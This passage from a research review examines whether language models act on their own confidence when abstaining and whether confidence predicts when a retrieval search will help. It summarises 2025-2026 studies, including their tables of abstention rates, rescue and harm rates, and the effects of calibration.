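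At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. But raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, so the 91% rate alone doesn't show that the models were following the threshold.

Abstention may have stayed flat with the extra line because it was already above 90% and had little room to rise. But it also did not rise without the line, when there was plenty of room. In four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, the higher threshold raised abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

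Decisions on individual questions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one, unless the threshold changes its confidence or the decisions are noisy. Without the extra line, an average of 13.5% of questions broke this pattern across five thresholds, and 40% did for one model.

Moon tested whether the models merely lacked a usable probability by giving them one. Each prompt contained the model's own answer, the probability that it was correct, the threshold rule and an instruction to either give the answer or abstain. The 12 models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means strictly following the rule and 0 means not responding to the threshold at all. The average was 0.182 when the prompt mentioned a quiz but included no actual question or answer. The models could apparently compare two numbers a little, but mostly failed to do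 so when the prompt included a real answer. Some also gave weight to their own assessment of the answer, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the comparison.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Qwen3-14B, one of the larger open models, reached 0.46 when applying the threshold to a supplied probability, but on ordinary questions, where it had to judge its own answers, the higher threshold raised its abstention by only 3.4 points.

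### When words and actions part

In Moon's tests, models answered questions on which their stated confidence exceeded the threshold an average of 6.2 percentage points more often than questions on which it fell short. If stated confidence governed abstention, the difference would be 100 points, because models would answer every question in the first group and decline every question in the second.

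Stated confidence was misleading in different ways for two of the models. The final version of Tulu 3 stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for 99% of its answers, and at t = 0.75 it abstained on only 5% of questions. Its abstentions were consistent with its stated confidence, but that confidence was much too high, and it scored below a policy of always abstaining. The final version of OLMo 3 stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for 93% of its answers, yet it abstained on 70% of questions at the same threshold, so it must have declined more than half of all the questions despite stating a confidence that high. Its stated confidence was a poor guide to both its accuracy and its behaviour.

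*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* shows more clearly that models can fail to use informative confidence estimates when deciding whether to abstain. The prompt set a penalty for wrong answers, ranging from 0.1 to 100, but neither stated confidence nor abstention changed much with the penalty. Confidence should stay the same, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is true, but a model should abstain far more often when the penalty is 100 than when it is 0.1. The researchers avoided much of the loss at high penalties by ignoring the models' own decisions and applying the best threshold to their stated confidence.

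### Taking the decision away from the model

The same approach helps separate bad estimates from bad decisions. Moon had models answer every question, recalibrated P(True) using questions with known answers, and used ordinary software to compare it with t. Compared with always abstaining, this method gained 0.092 points per question at t = 0.5, while the models' own decisions, with the "I abstain" line, gained 0.025. Deciding with perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have gained 0.237.

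The software gained 0.067 points by changing the decisions, mainly by answering 46% of questions instead of 7%. A perfect confidence estimate in place of P(True) would have added another 0.145. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, P(True) showed no clear advantage in choosing which answers to give. At the strict threshold of t = 0.75, the quality of the estimate was the larger problem. The external threshold earned only 0.012 more than always abstaining, and its advantage over the models' own decisions was too small to distinguish from zero.

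*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* makes a similar comparison on a single model, Qwen3-14B, and adds two kinds of training. The researchers used the scoring rule described earlier. In reinforcement learning, the model itself practised choosing between answering and abstaining, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The alternative left the answers alone and trained a separate selector, a modified copy of the model, on 8,000 proposed answers to predict which were correct. The main tests used two thresholds that the reinforcement learning had not covered, 0.65 and 0.85, and these are the averages:

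| Method | Points per question, TriviaQA | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Points per question, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning variants | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Threshold on raw P(True) | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 |
| Threshold on calibrated P(True) | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
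| Threshold on learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

(The two middle columns are for TriviaQA.)

Raw and calibrated P(True) rank the answers identically, with an AUROC of 0.779, so the improvement from −0.075 to 0.024 comes entirely from calibration. The selector also improved the ranking, raising the AUROC to 0.852. The better ranking mattered most at the threshold of 0.85, where calibrated P(True) let through only two of 2,000 answers. The selector let through 20.9%, and about 89% of those were right.

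Reinforcement learning also improved on the untrained model, but it did little to make decisions depend on the threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions that the best variant answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points. Another variant had the same changing thresholds in its prompts, but its rewards were always based on 0.75. Its share fell by 2.2 points, so matching the reward to the threshold did not appear to make the model more responsive to it.

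One reason may be how training compares responses. The model tries each question eight times, and training reinforces the responses that earn more than the others. A right answer always earns exactly 1 point more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold, so if none of the eight responses is an abstention, the threshold cancels out and the model learns nothing about it. Moon had trouble with a different method, which trained OLMo 3 on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, an untrained threshold, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. Asking for a reply of only a few words raised its answer rate at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%.

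These trials used modest training budgets, and neither rules out a better method. For now, an external threshold is more dependable, because making it stricter never leads to more answers. The selector also took under 2 hours to train, compared with nearly 24 for all the reinforcement-learning runs.

An external threshold cannot guarantee that answering will score better than abstaining. No method in the table beat always abstaining on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, when calibrated on TriviaQA. The selector ranked answers there decently (AUROC 0.787), but only about 54% of those that passed the 0.65 threshold were marked right. Strict grading explains part of the shortfall. After the researchers reviewed a sample of answers by hand, the selector's deficit against always abstaining shrank to 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Moon found a similar problem when applying a TriviaQA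 calibration to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At t = 0.75, 29% of answers passed the external threshold, and using it scored below always abstaining.

Every question had an answer, and the only alternative to answering was to abstain, so leaving out a second quantity caused none of these failures. A developer still needs to calibrate the estimate on questions like those users will ask, and should not rely on the model to apply the threshold itself.

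## Does low confidence show that a search will help?

A low p0 means that the closed-book answer is probably wrong, but not that a search will correct it. A system deciding whether to search therefore also needs to predict whether searching will help.

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) is the comparison of 35 methods mentioned earlier. Of these, 27 were general measures of uncertainty, such as how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, or how much several sampled answers resemble each other. For each measure, the researchers trained a simple classifier to decide from the score whether to search. The other eight were purpose-built systems, most of which can search several times for one question. All the methods used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as the main model and were tested on 500 questions from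 each of six datasets.

The researchers graded each method on accuracy, the share of final answers that contained the reference answer, and on self-knowledge, the AUROC with which the method's score separated questions the model could answer from memory from those it could not. The two grades were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.02. DRAGIN, which searches when the model gives a low probability to a content word, had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA (0.666), but its AUROC there was 0.52. SeaKR, which uses the model's internal activations, had the highest AUROC on Natural Questions (0.64), but its accuracy there was 0.406, below the 0.446 the model achieved without searching.

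Much of this mismatch probably comes from differences unrelated to confidence. DRAGIN averaged about two searches per TriviaQA question and rewrites its queries as it goes. The 27 uncertainty measures all used the same prompt and search tool, and across them the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.65. Self-knowledge seems to help when other things are equal, but a better search method can easily matter more.

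Deciding when to search also made little difference to accuracy on most of the datasets. With the five measures the researchers studied most closely, the system searched on at least 90% of questions in four of the six datasets, so its accuracy was within 0.01 of always searching. The clearest exception was TriviaQA, where accuracy was 0.610 when the system always searched, 0.636 when it never searched, and between 0.640 and 0.650 when it used these measures and searched on less than a third of the questions. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.02, so even these gains are uncertain.

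None of the AUROCs in this comparison measures how well a score predicts search benefit.

### Confidence and measured benefit

Sah and colleagues tested this more directly by having each model answer every question with and without a search. They used 3,000 questions from six datasets and three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5), for a total of 9,000 question-model pairs. They graded answers with F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, and measured the benefit of searching as the F1 with a search minus the F1 without one.

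Stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.28 to 0.31 with the quality of the final answer, depending on the model. Low confidence correlated more weakly with the benefit of searching, at 0.154. Searching improved the score in 35.4% of cases, and low confidence predicted these cases with an AUROC of 0.628.

Some of that ranking may reflect differences between datasets. Searching helped much more on SQuAD than on TriviaQA, and Gemini and Claude were less confident on SQuAD. A confidence score that depended only on which dataset a question came from would therefore have an AUROC above 0.5, even though it couldn't help choose which questions within a dataset to search for.

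The researchers also compared complete systems, including the confidence gate described earlier.

| Policy | Share of questions searched | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 0.401 |
| Search on random questions, as many per dataset and model as the gate | 79% | 0.459 |
| Always search | 100% | 0.467 |
| Confidence gate | 79% | 0.483 |
| Oracle: the better of the two answers, with and without a search | – | 0.523 |

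The gate scored 0.016 higher overall than always searching, but choosing the right questions probably didn't cause the gain. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.666 with the gate and 0.651 when always searching. It searched on every question in both cases, so the choice of questions can't explain the difference. Across all six datasets, GPT-5.5 searched on 98.5% of questions with the gate and gained an average of 0.016, the same as the overall gain.

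The gated system also differs from the others by having the model give a provisional answer and a confidence before any search. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the systems' steps. GPT-5.5 also ran with its default randomness, so its answers can vary between runs, but chance alone seems unlikely to produce a gain on all six datasets.

Another of their analyses avoids this problem by reusing the stored answers from the systems that never searched and always searched. For Gemini, using the confidence threshold to choose between those answers gave an F1 of 0.500, with searches on 62.6% of questions. Always searching also averaged 0.500, and the published results for each dataset imply that searching on the same share of questions, chosen at random, would have given about 0.484. The comparison is approximate because the analysis leaves out responses without a readable confidence.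 Using confidence therefore avoided more than a third of Gemini's searches with little or no loss in F1, but it did not improve on searching every time.

The significance tests are consistent with this. Of the 18 comparisons between the gate and always searching, one for each combination of dataset and model, only three showed a significant difference. Two favoured the gate, and in both it searched on more than 90% of questions. In the third, the gate skipped 55% of Gemini's searches on Natural Questions, and F1 fell from 0.415 to 0.368.

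### How a search spoils a right answer

A gate can produce better answers than always searching only if some searches do harm. In a small test in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without passages. Its accuracy was about six points lower when the researchers gave it ordinary retrieved passages and told it to answer only from them. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it replied "San Francisco 49ers" from memory, but "Not enough information" after a search that missed the relevant text. When the researchers supplied true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. The instruction probably caused much of this, and many real systems use a similar one to discourage invented answers.

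Estimates of how often models lose right answers when they are given retrieved text vary widely. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested eleven models on chemistry questions with a system that searches repeatedly. On average, the models lost 6.7% of the answers they had got right from memory, from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports much higher rates for GPT-4o, which departed from its correct answers from memory in 37.8% of cases when given clean passages and in 56.8% when all the passages were wrong.

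In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah show how much the source of the passages matters. In some settings, each question came with its own small pool of candidate passages, which usually contained the answer. In the others, the system searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. They tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on about 2,000 questions in each setting, and counted an answer as right if it contained a reference answer.

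| Questions | Model | Source | Closed-book accuracy | With one passage | With five | Rescued by five | Harmed by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 8B | Pool | 0.541 | 0.777 | 0.841 | 0.337 | 0.037 |
| Natural Questions | 8B | Pool | 0.237 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.443 | 0.021 |
| MS MARCO | 8B | Pool | 0.147 | 0.304 | 0.308 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | Wikipedia | 0.541 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.147 | 0.132 |
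| Natural Questions | 8B | Wikipedia | 0.237 | 0.278 | 0.323 | 0.169 | 0.084 |
| TriviaQA | 32B | Wikipedia | 0.682 | 0.570 | 0.616 | 0.092 | 0.158 |
| Natural Questions | 32B | Wikipedia | 0.348 | 0.290 | 0.346 | 0.123 | 0.125 |

The two TriviaQA rows for the 8B model use the same questions and closed-book answers. Five passages from the pools raised accuracy by 30 points, while five from Wikipedia raised it by just over one point. The larger model did worse on TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages than without them.

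These rates give r and h from earlier, the chances that a search corrects a wrong answer and that it makes a right answer wrong. For the 8B model on TriviaQA, r is 73% and h is 7% with the pools, compared with 32% and 24% with Wikipedia. If both rates were the same at every level of confidence, a search would raise the chance of a right answer whenever p0 was below r/(r + h), which is 0.91 with the pools and 0.57 with Wikipedia. On a question with a p0 of 0.75, the model should therefore read passages from the pool but not from Wikipedia. Its confidence is the same in both cases, so a threshold tuned with one source can be badly wrong for another.

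### What a gate has to rank

A gate that searches on half of the questions should do better than searching on a random half. The researchers derive an exact expression for the difference. Let D be the change in correctness from searching on a question, which is 1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 otherwise. Let S be 1 if the gate searches on the question and 0 if it doesn't.

The gate's accuracy is the closed-book accuracy plus the average of S × D over all questions. A random choice of equally many questions has an expected accuracy equal to the closed-book accuracy plus the average of S times the average of D. Subtracting one from the other gives

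accuracy of gate − accuracy of random choice = average(S × D) − average(S) × average(D) = Cov(S, D).

The right-hand side is the covariance of S and D. It is positive if the gate searches on questions that benefit more from a search than the average question does.

For example, suppose that searching on ten questions would rescue four answers, harm one and leave five wrong. The average of D is 0.3, so searching on a random five adds 0.15 to accuracy on average. A gate that searches on five questions, including three with rescued answers but not the harmed one, adds 0.3, so the covariance is 0.15. But the five questions with the lowest confidence scores could be the five that stay wrong. A gate that searched on those would add nothing, which is 0.15 less than a random choice adds on average, even though the scores had correctly identified five wrong answers.

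The signal therefore has to rank questions by how much searching would improve the answer, as the optimal rule for cascades also requires. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise treats the benefit of retrieval and the quality of the final answer as separate things to predict.

The researchers also prove that when the system can search on every question, no gate can beat the accuracy of the better of always searching and never searching by more than the smaller of the rescue rate and the harm rate. An ideal gate reaches this limit. It gets a question right if either the closed-book answer or the answer after a search is right, so its accuracy is the closed-book accuracy plus the rescue rate, or equivalently the accuracy of always searching plus the harm rate.

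With the pools, the ideal gate for the 8B model on TriviaQA would score 0.541 + 0.337 = 0.878, only 0.037 more than always searching, because few searches do harm. With Wikipedia, it would score 0.688, about 0.13 more than always searching. So a gate has room to improve answers only if searching rescues a substantial share of them and harms another substantial share.

The same argument applies to F1, with the average improvement and average loss replacing the two rates. In Sah and colleagues' results, the oracle scored 0.122 higher than never searching and 0.056 higher than always searching, so any method of choosing between those stored answers could gain at most 0.056 over always searching. Some of that gain may be unattainable, because an oracle that picks the better of two answers also benefits from random variation between them.

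The limit does not apply when the system cannot search on every question, because choosing the right questions to search can then be valuable even if no search does harm. The researchers tested 22 settings, including fifteen smaller ones. In 11 of the 22, the actual gain from using confidence exceeded the limit at an average of half a passage per question.

### The first passage and the next four

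Dong, Qin and Shah tested how well confidence ranks D, measuring confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the closed-book answer. Among questions whose correctness changed when the model read one passage, low confidence separated the rescues from the harms with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.74 in the seven main settings. When they repeated the test for the step from one passage to five, the AUROC fell to between 0.44 and 0.58.

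The result for the first passage is less impressive than it looks. A passage can only rescue a wrong closed-book answer or harm a right one, so this AUROC measures how well confidence separates wrong answers from right ones among the questions that the passage affects. It leaves out the questions that stay wrong after a search, which are the wasted searches in the ten-question example. Sah and colleagues counted those questions as cases without benefit, which may partly explain why their AUROC was only 0.628.

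The second step has no such built-in connection. The model has already read one passage, and reading four more could correct or spoil its new answer. Closed-book confidence barely predicts which will happen, presumably because the outcome depends on how well the search tool ranked the passages. Combining several signals available before the search didn't help either, with AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.60.

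The search tool's own similarity scores sometimes did better than confidence. They ranked the benefit of reading five passages instead of one with an AUROC of 0.69 in the Natural Questions pools and 0.61 in the MS MARCO pools, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 for confidence. They showed no clear advantage with the TriviaQA pools or Wikipedia. For the first Wikipedia passage, they separated rescues from harms about as well as confidence or better, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76. A system gets these scores only after searching, so it can't use them to decide whether to search, but it could use them to decide whether to read the results or keep its closed-book answer.

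Signals taken from the question alone seem weaker still. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, found that statistics such as the rarity of a question's words correlated with the gain from retrieval at only about 0 to 0.1.

### How much the gate gains

*Know Before You Fetch* compares confidence gates with simple policies that ignore the question and either read a fixed number of passages every time or choose at random between two fixed numbers. Both kinds of policy had the same cap on the average number of passages per question. The researchers tuned both on one set of questions and tested them on another. The table shows how much more accurate the gate was than the best simple policy, first under the same cap and then when both took the same time.

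| Setting | Cap of 0.5 passages | Cap of 2 passages | Cap of 0.5, same time | Cap of 2, same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | +0.075 | +0.011 | −0.061 | −0.030 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | +0.054 | +0.002 | −0.162 | −0.033 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | +0.021 | 0.000 | −0.062 | −0.004 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | +0.037 | +0.051 | +0.031 | +0.044 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | +0.029 | +0.006 | −0.025 | −0.027 |
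| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | +0.012 | +0.035 | +0.011 | +0.032 |

At a cap of half a passage, some questions get no passage, and choosing them by confidence worked better than choosing at random in all seven settings. The advantage over random choice was largest for the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pools. Searches there usually succeed, so p1 is high for most questions, and those with the lowest p0 tend to gain the most from a search. This is close to the case where accuracy after deferral is constant and confidence alone is enough.

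With a cap of two passages, the gain in the pools nearly disappeared, as the limit would suggest. The simple policy beat the gate when it could read two or three passages for every question, by 0.013 on TriviaQA with a cap of two and by 0.021 on Natural Questions with a cap of three. Researchers who compare their gate only with a system that always reads five passages can miss this advantage.

The gate did best with the 8B model on TriviaQA and Wikipedia, where it gained 0.051 at a cap of two and skipped the search on 61% of questions. That gain was about the same under exact match and F1, but the 32B model's gain of 0.035 on Natural Questions shrank to 0.006 under exact match and 0.004 under F1. The 32B model writes longer answers after reading passages, and the main criterion accepts any answer that contains the reference.

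The confidence gate did not always improve results where better search decisions could have. For the 8B model on Natural Questions with Wikipedia, an ideal gate that only chose when to search would have gained 0.117 at a cap of two, but the confidence gate gained 0.006, which was not statistically significant. Searching helps this model on average, so each skipped search has an expected loss, and confidence did not identify the harmful searches well enough to offset it.

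### When confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones

The gate depends on confidence to indicate, at least, which closed-book answers are wrong. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a case where confidence didn't do this. They gave Qwen2.5-32B 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three medical benchmarks and measured confidence as the difference in probability between its two most probable options.

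On ordinary licensing-exam questions, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.781, but searching raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 74.6%. On specialist questions from MedXpertQA, searching raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%, but the AUROC was 0.506, where 0.5 is chance. She et al. conclude that confidence fails on the questions where searching helps most, and they recommend always searching when nobody has checked the confidence score on the type of question being asked.

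The recommendation is reasonable, but the evidence for a general paradox is weaker. Each specialist question has ten options. If the model knew 5% of the answers and guessed at random on the rest, it would score about 14.5%. Roughly two-thirds of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, which no confidence score could pick out.

A gate also had little room to improve accuracy on these questions. Searching corrected 66 answers and harmed 13, so even an ideal gate would have beaten always searching by only about 2.6 points. This figure is approximate because the counts do not exactly match the reported accuracies. When the researchers tried a range of thresholds, the best one sent every question to the search tool. Reusing a threshold from easier questions is risky because a model that is confidently wrong would then skip necessary searches.

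She and colleagues also tested the stated confidence of five newer models on 200 questions from each benchmark. On the specialist questions, AUROC ranged from 0.408 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.614 for Qwen3.7-Plus. Three of the models had AUROCs above 0.8 on the ordinary exam, so their confidence was much less informative on the specialist questions. The other two were near chance on the ordinary exam, at 0.542 and 0.461, but their accuracies were above 90%, so those figures are based on few wrong answers. The test shows that the newer models' confidence can be a poor guide to correctness, but it did not measure how much searching helped them.

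### Paying for the score

To get a closed-book confidence estimate, the model must first answer from memory, which can take almost as long as answering from a passage. *Know Before You Fetch* reports timings from a single H100 GPU. On the TriviaQA pools, the closed-book call took 107 milliseconds on average, while retrieving one passage and answering from it took 146. Most of the time went into writing the answer, at about 27 milliseconds per token for the 8B model, and reading a longer prompt added comparatively little.

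The gate makes a closed-book call on every question and avoids a second call only when it skips the search. If the closed-book call takes time c, the search and second call together take L, and the gate skips a share s of the searches, its average time is c + (1 − s)L. The gate is faster than always searching, which takes L, only if s is greater than c/L, which here is 107/146, or 73%. To be faster than a system that always reads five passages, it must skip more than 39% of searches, a lower share because five passages take longer to process.

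With the pools and a cap of two passages, the gate skipped only 19% of searches on TriviaQA and none on the other two datasets, so the extra closed-book call turned its small gains into losses (last two columns of the table). Even the large gains at a cap of half a passage disappeared, because a system with time for that call could have used the time to read a passage for every question. The gate kept its advantage in three of the four Wikipedia settings, where it skipped between 60% and 86% of searches at a cap of two.

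These figures depend on very fast retrieval. The researchers assumed an index in the graphics processor's memory that returns one passage in 18 milliseconds. If the search took one second, the required share on the TriviaQA pools would fall from 73% to below 10%. A gate could then save a lot of time even if it skipped few searches. Processing many questions at once would also change the figures.

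The extra call also explains why Sah and colleagues' gate used more tokens than always searching. Moskvoretskii and colleagues count calls to the model and report at most two per question for the uncertainty measures. But for measures that compare several sampled answers, the reported number is one plus the average number of searches, so the counts seem to leave out the extra samples. Those measures probably require more computation than the comparison suggests.

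### When to act on low confidence

A model's confidence is evidence of whether its answer is already right, and so of whether a search could correct a mistake or spoil a right answer. It is not good evidence of whether a particular search will find what the model needs. Confidence is still enough to choose which questions to search when the system can run only a few searches and most would succeed. It also helps when searches often spoil right answers, provided that the gate skips enough searches to justify the closed-book call. If the system can search for every question and searches rarely do harm, searching every time is simpler and about as accurate.

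A developer can find out which situation applies by labelling a sample of questions and measuring the rescue and harm rates, but choosing a policy from a small sample is harder. Dong, Qin and Shah simulated this choice with samples of 400 questions. They used a rule that selects the fastest policy whose accuracy on the sample is within 0.01 of that of the best fixed number of passages. For the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pools, the choice matched the one based on all the data in 98% of trials. For the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, where the gate was most valuable, it matched in 17% of trials, and in 56% the chosen policy was more than 0.01 less accurate than the best fixed number of passages. A more cautious version of the rule reduced that 56% to 10%.

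## Can calibration or training turn confidence into an estimate of search benefit?

Low confidence predicted search benefit only weakly in the experiment by Sah and colleagues. A developer could try to improve the prediction by recalibrating the score or by training a predictor on records of how searching changed earlier answers.

### What recalibration leaves alone

Suppose a model answers three questions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and recalibration turns these into 0.75, 0.5 and 0.2. A gate that searches below 0.85 on the old scale and one that searches below 0.6 on the new scale both search on the second and third questions. This recalibration keeps the questions in the same order, so every threshold on one scale has an equivalent on the other. A developer who tunes the threshold on sample questions will therefore get the same gate with or without recalibration.

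Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) proved this for any strictly increasing recalibration in *Calibration Is Not Control*. They also tested it on language-model agents doing simulated household tasks, where a monitor decides whether the agent should continue, hand the task to an expert or quit. They measured the monitor's regret, or how much less its choices earned on average than the best available action. Platt scaling, which passes scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret was still 0.318 after they chose new thresholds. Isotonic regression fits a step function instead, so it can give different scores the same value. This loses information, and it raised the regret of a second score from 0.358 to 0.462.

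Recalibration does make a difference when the threshold is fixed. If the gate in the example searches whenever confidence is below 0.7, it searches on one question before recalibration and on two afterwards. Fixing the threshold makes sense when a scoring rule determines it, as in the choice between answering and abstaining, where calibrating P(True) helped a lot. But a scoring rule alone can't determine the p0 below which a system should search, because that threshold also depends on p1.

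### One threshold, two scales

*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) isolated the effect of recalibration by reusing stored answers. Three models answered 1,852 questions from HotpotQA and 605 from MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each model answered from memory, then again after each of three batches of passages, and stated its confidence each time.

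Chhikara then ran a gate over the stored answers. The gate accepts an answer if its confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise moves on to the next batch. If the confidence is too low after the third batch, it declines to answer. One version used the raw confidence, and the other used confidence recalibrated by isotonic regression on closed-book answers to 4,910 other questions. Both versions had the same answers and passages available, so any difference in the results comes from the recalibration. Each arrow in the table leads from the raw version to the recalibrated one.

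| Model and questions | Accuracy of answers given (%) | Questions answered (%) | Overall accuracy (%) | Searches per question | Overall accuracy, always three searches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 42.1 → 83.1 | 100.0 → 55.7 | 42.1 → 46.3 | 0.07 → 2.44 | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 70.9 → 89.0 | 99.6 → 88.5 | 70.7 → 78.7 | 0.44 → 1.43 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 60.9 → 79.9 | 99.9 → 95.0 | 60.9 → 75.9 | 0.42 → 1.40 | 87.5 |
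| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 15.9 → 45.5 | 99.7 → 7.3 | 15.9 → 3.3 | 0.26 → 2.92 | 54.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 49.9 → 80.3 | 91.4 → 36.0 | 45.6 → 28.9 | 1.16 → 2.59 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 43.7 → 59.5 | 95.4 → 65.3 | 41.7 → 38.8 | 1.10 → 2.14 | 60.3 |

Recalibration raised accuracy on answered questions by 15.8 to 41.0 points. Overall accuracy, which counts every declined question as a failure, rose by 4.2 to 15.0 points on HotpotQA but fell by 2.9 to 16.7 points on MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, the recalibrated gate searched more but still declined many more questions.

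Whether that is worse depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the scoring used earlier (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0 for abstaining and −0.1 per search), GPT-OSS-120B would average about −0.12 on MuSiQue with the raw gate and −0.04 with the recalibrated one. Recalibration therefore improves the score even though overall accuracy falls by 16.7 points, but abstaining on every question without searching would score 0, which is better than either gate.

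Reading all three batches gave the highest overall accuracy in every case. But Chhikara built the batches from the datasets' own supporting passages, mixed with plausible distractors, which makes searching look better than it usually is. On average, reading another batch corrected a wrong answer 17.7% of the time and turned a right answer wrong 3.6% of the time.

Chhikara concludes that a system needs a separate estimate of the benefit of searching. That is right in principle, but the study doesn't measure how well confidence predicts which questions benefit from another batch, so it can't show how much a separate estimate would add.

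### Calibration doesn't last

The recalibration also became less accurate as the models read more. Chhikara measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. For Mistral's closed-book answers, recalibration reduced this error from 44.2 points to 2.5. Recalibration still reduced the error for all three models after the first and second batches. After the third, it raised Mistral's error from 15.4 points to 23.0 and the other two models' errors by about two points.

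After the third batch, Mistral stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for 2,293 of its 2,457 answers. The stated confidence for these 2,293 answers averaged 0.93, and 78.9% of them were right. The recalibration lowered that average to 0.557 because closed-book answers with such high confidence had been right much less often. The gate therefore rejected many answers that were probably right.

Part of the problem is that one recalibration had to serve both datasets. At that stage, 54.9% of Mistral's MuSiQue answers and 83.0% of its HotpotQA answers were correct, so a confidence of 0.557 is about right for MuSiQue but far too low for HotpotQA. Chhikara suggests recalibrating separately for each stage of retrieval, or again whenever new labelled answers become available. Judging by the table, each kind of question may also need its own recalibration.

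Like calibration, hidden-state classifiers can go out of date. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, found that these classifiers stop working when the model itself is being trained. They used two of them while teaching small Qwen models to search. One predicts whether the model could answer from memory, and the other predicts whether deleting the retrieved text would change the answer. A correct answer after a search earns more reward if the model probably couldn't have answered from memory and the answer depends on the retrieved text, which comes close to rewarding rescues.

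At the 150th checkpoint, unchanged classifiers had AUROCs of about 0.5 for the first prediction and 0.6 for the second. Refitting them every 25 updates kept the AUROCs at about 0.8 and 0.9. Hidden-state classifiers therefore need retesting after the model is updated. Thresholds can also go out of date, and *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?* (2026) recommends reporting whether a threshold chosen on one sample keeps to the search budget on later questions.

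### Level and gain

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, measured how well search benefit can be predicted. Their largest test used 1,632 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. A DeepSeek model, given no documents at the start, answered each question either by reasoning alone or with up to three searches. The first option is therefore a closed-book answer, and the difference in success between the two is p1 − p0.

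The researchers ran each option four times, because a single pair of runs can be misleading. If a model has a 50% chance of being right with or without a search, the search has no benefit. Yet in a quarter of pairs, only the run with a search will be right, which looks like a rescue, and in another quarter only the run without one will be right, which looks like a harm. To remove this noise, the researchers scored right answers as 1 and wrong ones as 0, then multiplied the scores of different runs. If p1 is the chance of being right with a search and p0 the chance without, the product of two independent runs averages p1² when both use a search, p0² when neither does, and p1p0 when only one does. These products give an unbiased estimate of p1² + p0² − 2p1p0, which equals (p1 − p0)², the square of the search benefit.

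Searching raised the chance of a right answer by 5.7 points on average. The gain had a standard deviation of 21.4 points across questions, so there is plenty of real variation to predict.

The researchers also asked a model to forecast, before any attempt, the chance of success with and without a search. They then recalibrated these forecasts using 120 other questions. Unlike the recalibrations described above, this one could change the order of the questions, because each corrected probability depended on both forecasts.

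They scored the forecasts by Brier error, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (again 1 or 0). For a pair of forecasts, this error has a useful split. Call the average of the two probabilities the level, and the probability with a search minus the one without it the gain. If the forecast level is off by a and the forecast gain by b, the two forecasts are off by a − b/2 and a + b/2. The average of the squares of these errors is a² + b²/4, so

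expected Brier error = (error in level)² + ¼ × (error in gain)² + chance.

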